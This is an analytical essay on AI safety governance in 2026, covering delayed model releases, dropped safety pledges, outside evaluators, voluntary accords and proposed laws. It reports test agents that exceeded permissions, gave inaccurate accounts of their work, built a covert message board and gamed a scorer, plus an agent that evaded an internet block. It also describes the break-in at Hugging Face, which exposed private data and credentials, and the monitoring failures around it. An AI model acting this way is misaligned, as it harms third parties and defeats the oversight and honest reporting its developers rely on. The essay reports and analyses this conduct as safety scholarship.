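Later that month OpenAI shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results in internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had intended to launch the model in October and use it in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In the tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking first. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and did so more than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

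Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the new model was less "lazy" when a task became difficult. Customers want persistence, but a persistent model may be more likely to overstep its permissions. By pausing the release, OpenAI gave up something it could have sold, which is good evidence against the idea that companies treat safety tests as a formality. It gave up less than it might have, since it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. OpenAI also set the safety standard itself and could lower it next time.

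### Pledges that companies withdrew

Other commitments did not last. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, after both of its leaders left. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Nobody outside either company could prevent these changes, just as outsiders could not stop Twitter from cutting its fairness team.

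Anthropic nonetheless postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make later models more capable.

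Removing the pledge thus left Anthropic free to decide when a delay is necessary and made it harder to accuse the company of breaking its word, but it did not end delays.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a delay took place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the training begin. The post still takes the view that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that there was a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Some of the best evidence for a safety measure therefore comes from disclosures made under securities law, which is meant to protect investors.

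Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all work had stopped for six weeks, a company improving at that rate would still have made more progress that year than in the year before.

### The attack on Hugging Face

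Policies about releasing models do not cover everything that can go wrong before release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. An internal model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. An agent passes a task by breaking into a program and retrieving a hidden piece of data. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs, and had switched some safeguards off to see what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some tasks may have had no solution. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

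The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with each other, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had used a message board they had made and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Two of the investigators worked for METR, and the third was from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, some after noting in their reasoning that it went beyond their assigned task.

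Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with their own records. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on agents searching online for solutions, and its account may describe how the search began.

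OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain the check the agents had anticipated. A flag alone would have been enough, so the attack did not raise their scores, but it exposed some of Hugging Face's private data and the credentials for several of its systems.

Researchers have worried for years about people who pursue a metric rather than the purpose it serves. In this incident, an AI model did so and harmed another company. OpenAI found that milder forms of this cheating, such as searching for hidden files or the test's own code, had become more common during an earlier stage of the model's training, which had rewarded them.

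### The warnings before the attack

According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After a second alarm on July 5, OpenAI shut down the affected system and made repairs, but the managers in charge did not realize that agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents soon built a new message board.

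OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. The safeguards on its public products were not running, though OpenAI says they would have caught the attack. Staff may have tolerated strange behaviour because it occurred in a test, where such behaviour is part of what evaluators want to see. This resembles the framing trap that Selbst and co-authors described for fairness, since OpenAI had thought carefully about the model but too little about the system it was being tested in.

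In response, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back a larger run until August 28. It wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Another incident followed on September 20, when an agent in training got around a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In July, eight days had passed between the first intrusion at Hugging Face and the alarm that led OpenAI to investigate. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training again and resumed it on October 1, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI has also built a central system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision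 to intervene, and any job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case.

The faster alarm is a real improvement, and OpenAI demonstrated it in an incident rather than on a benchmark. However, the September agent did much less than the July agents, and two incidents are too few to establish a trend.

### A COMPAS moment for safety?

ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS turned an abstract worry about algorithms into a public argument, and the Hugging Face attack did something similar for loss of control. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". The attack had a named victim and nobody had ordered it, so people who had dismissed such behaviour as science fiction now had to account for a real case.

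But ProPublica used public court records and published enough for Northpointe and independent statisticians to check and dispute its work, whereas Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI. They spent six days at its offices and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts and invited them back twice to fill gaps. But it could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning.

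The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report mentions it. They also disclose that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing choices. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own handling of events, so it couldn't settle whether the company had been careless. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

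The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of such incidents in more depth. This would require access that a journalist could not get through a records request. The researchers would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed.

The COMPAS dispute also gave researchers everywhere a measurable problem to work on, and critics think they concentrated on it too much. Something similar may already be happening with the Hugging Face attack. Seven weeks after the attack ended, OpenAI had a test based on it that combined the hardest ExploitGym tasks with tempting but forbidden targets. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of trials, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far.

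Mint reports that Astra did worse in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, where it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software that the target relies on. Both tests concern whether a model stays within its permissions, but they rank the two models in opposite orders. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect explicit restrictions and then tested it on a kind of failure the company already knew about. Astra may have learned not to repeat that failure, or evaluation awareness may have helped it recognise the test. Either way, a perfect score is weak evidence that it would avoid new kinds of failure. The institute's result suggests that the best way to avoid relying too much on one test is to have somebody else run a different one.

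### How outside evaluators got in

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this way of influencing competitors a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others copy it to attract staff and customers. In 2020 Critch made a similar argument about research.

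On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of organisations but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, because it decides what each evaluator needs to see.

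Apollo's terms are better than those of many auditors. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. By comparison, the reviewer of Meta's advertising system recalculates a metric from figures that Meta supplies. The practice spread from one company to another, as Amodei hoped, but if thezvi is right, it became weaker in the process.

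### Victims, courts and voluntary rules

The Black employees at Duke Power could sue because a statute already banned discrimination and they could show how a test had kept them out of better jobs. Most of what AI safety researchers fear has not happened yet, so nobody can sue over it, and the worst catastrophes might leave no survivors to bring a case.

Hugging Face is an exception because it was the victim of a familiar kind of harm. But laws against computer intrusion usually depend on intent, and no person directed this attack. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes two federal efforts to use existing law. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and a White House task force is considering whether liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. A rule against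 deception mainly lets officials act when a company misleads people, so it might encourage companies to promise less.

The main federal initiative specifically on safety is voluntary. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it is one page long. It has four layers:

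1. Companies monitor their models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. Outside auditors check the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure that managers act on them.

None of these layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement. It might still acquire some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might one day judge a careless developer by that standard, but only in a case brought by someone who had suffered harm.

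Other governments have gone further. Illinois has a safety audit law, and the European Union has powers over general-purpose AI models. Courts have had little chance to interpret these new rules. New York's experience with bias audits suggests that their effect will depend on what auditors have to check and whether officials look for companies that don't comply.

Fairness metrics had a stronger legal basis than safety thresholds do. After federal agencies turned against disparate impact in 2025 and 2026, workers could still sue under a statute that only Congress can repeal. Nobody had a comparable right to sue when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

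### From safety to security

Governments can also change what counts as safety. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

The British change narrowed the institute's work, though not in the way that critics of fairness metrics describe. It removed much of what AI safety shared with fairness and kept several of the dangers that worried AI safety's founders. It also left the institute with questions that evidence can often settle, such as whether a model can break into a computer. People who wanted the government to examine discrimination by AI lost more than people who worried about catastrophe.

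### Thresholds as law

In his November essay, Amodei proposes giving capability thresholds legal force. He wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to test the most advanced models. The law would block a company from training or deploying a model above certain thresholds unless its safety and security had improved accordingly. He also thinks a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

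Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Anthropic could plausibly benefit from such rules, since a large company can afford tests and delays that might ruin a small one. The proposal would still address the main weakness of OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's delays, which is that the developer makes the final judgment about its own model. But a public tester would also have to decide how to interpret a perfect score on a benchmark that may have been in the model's training data.
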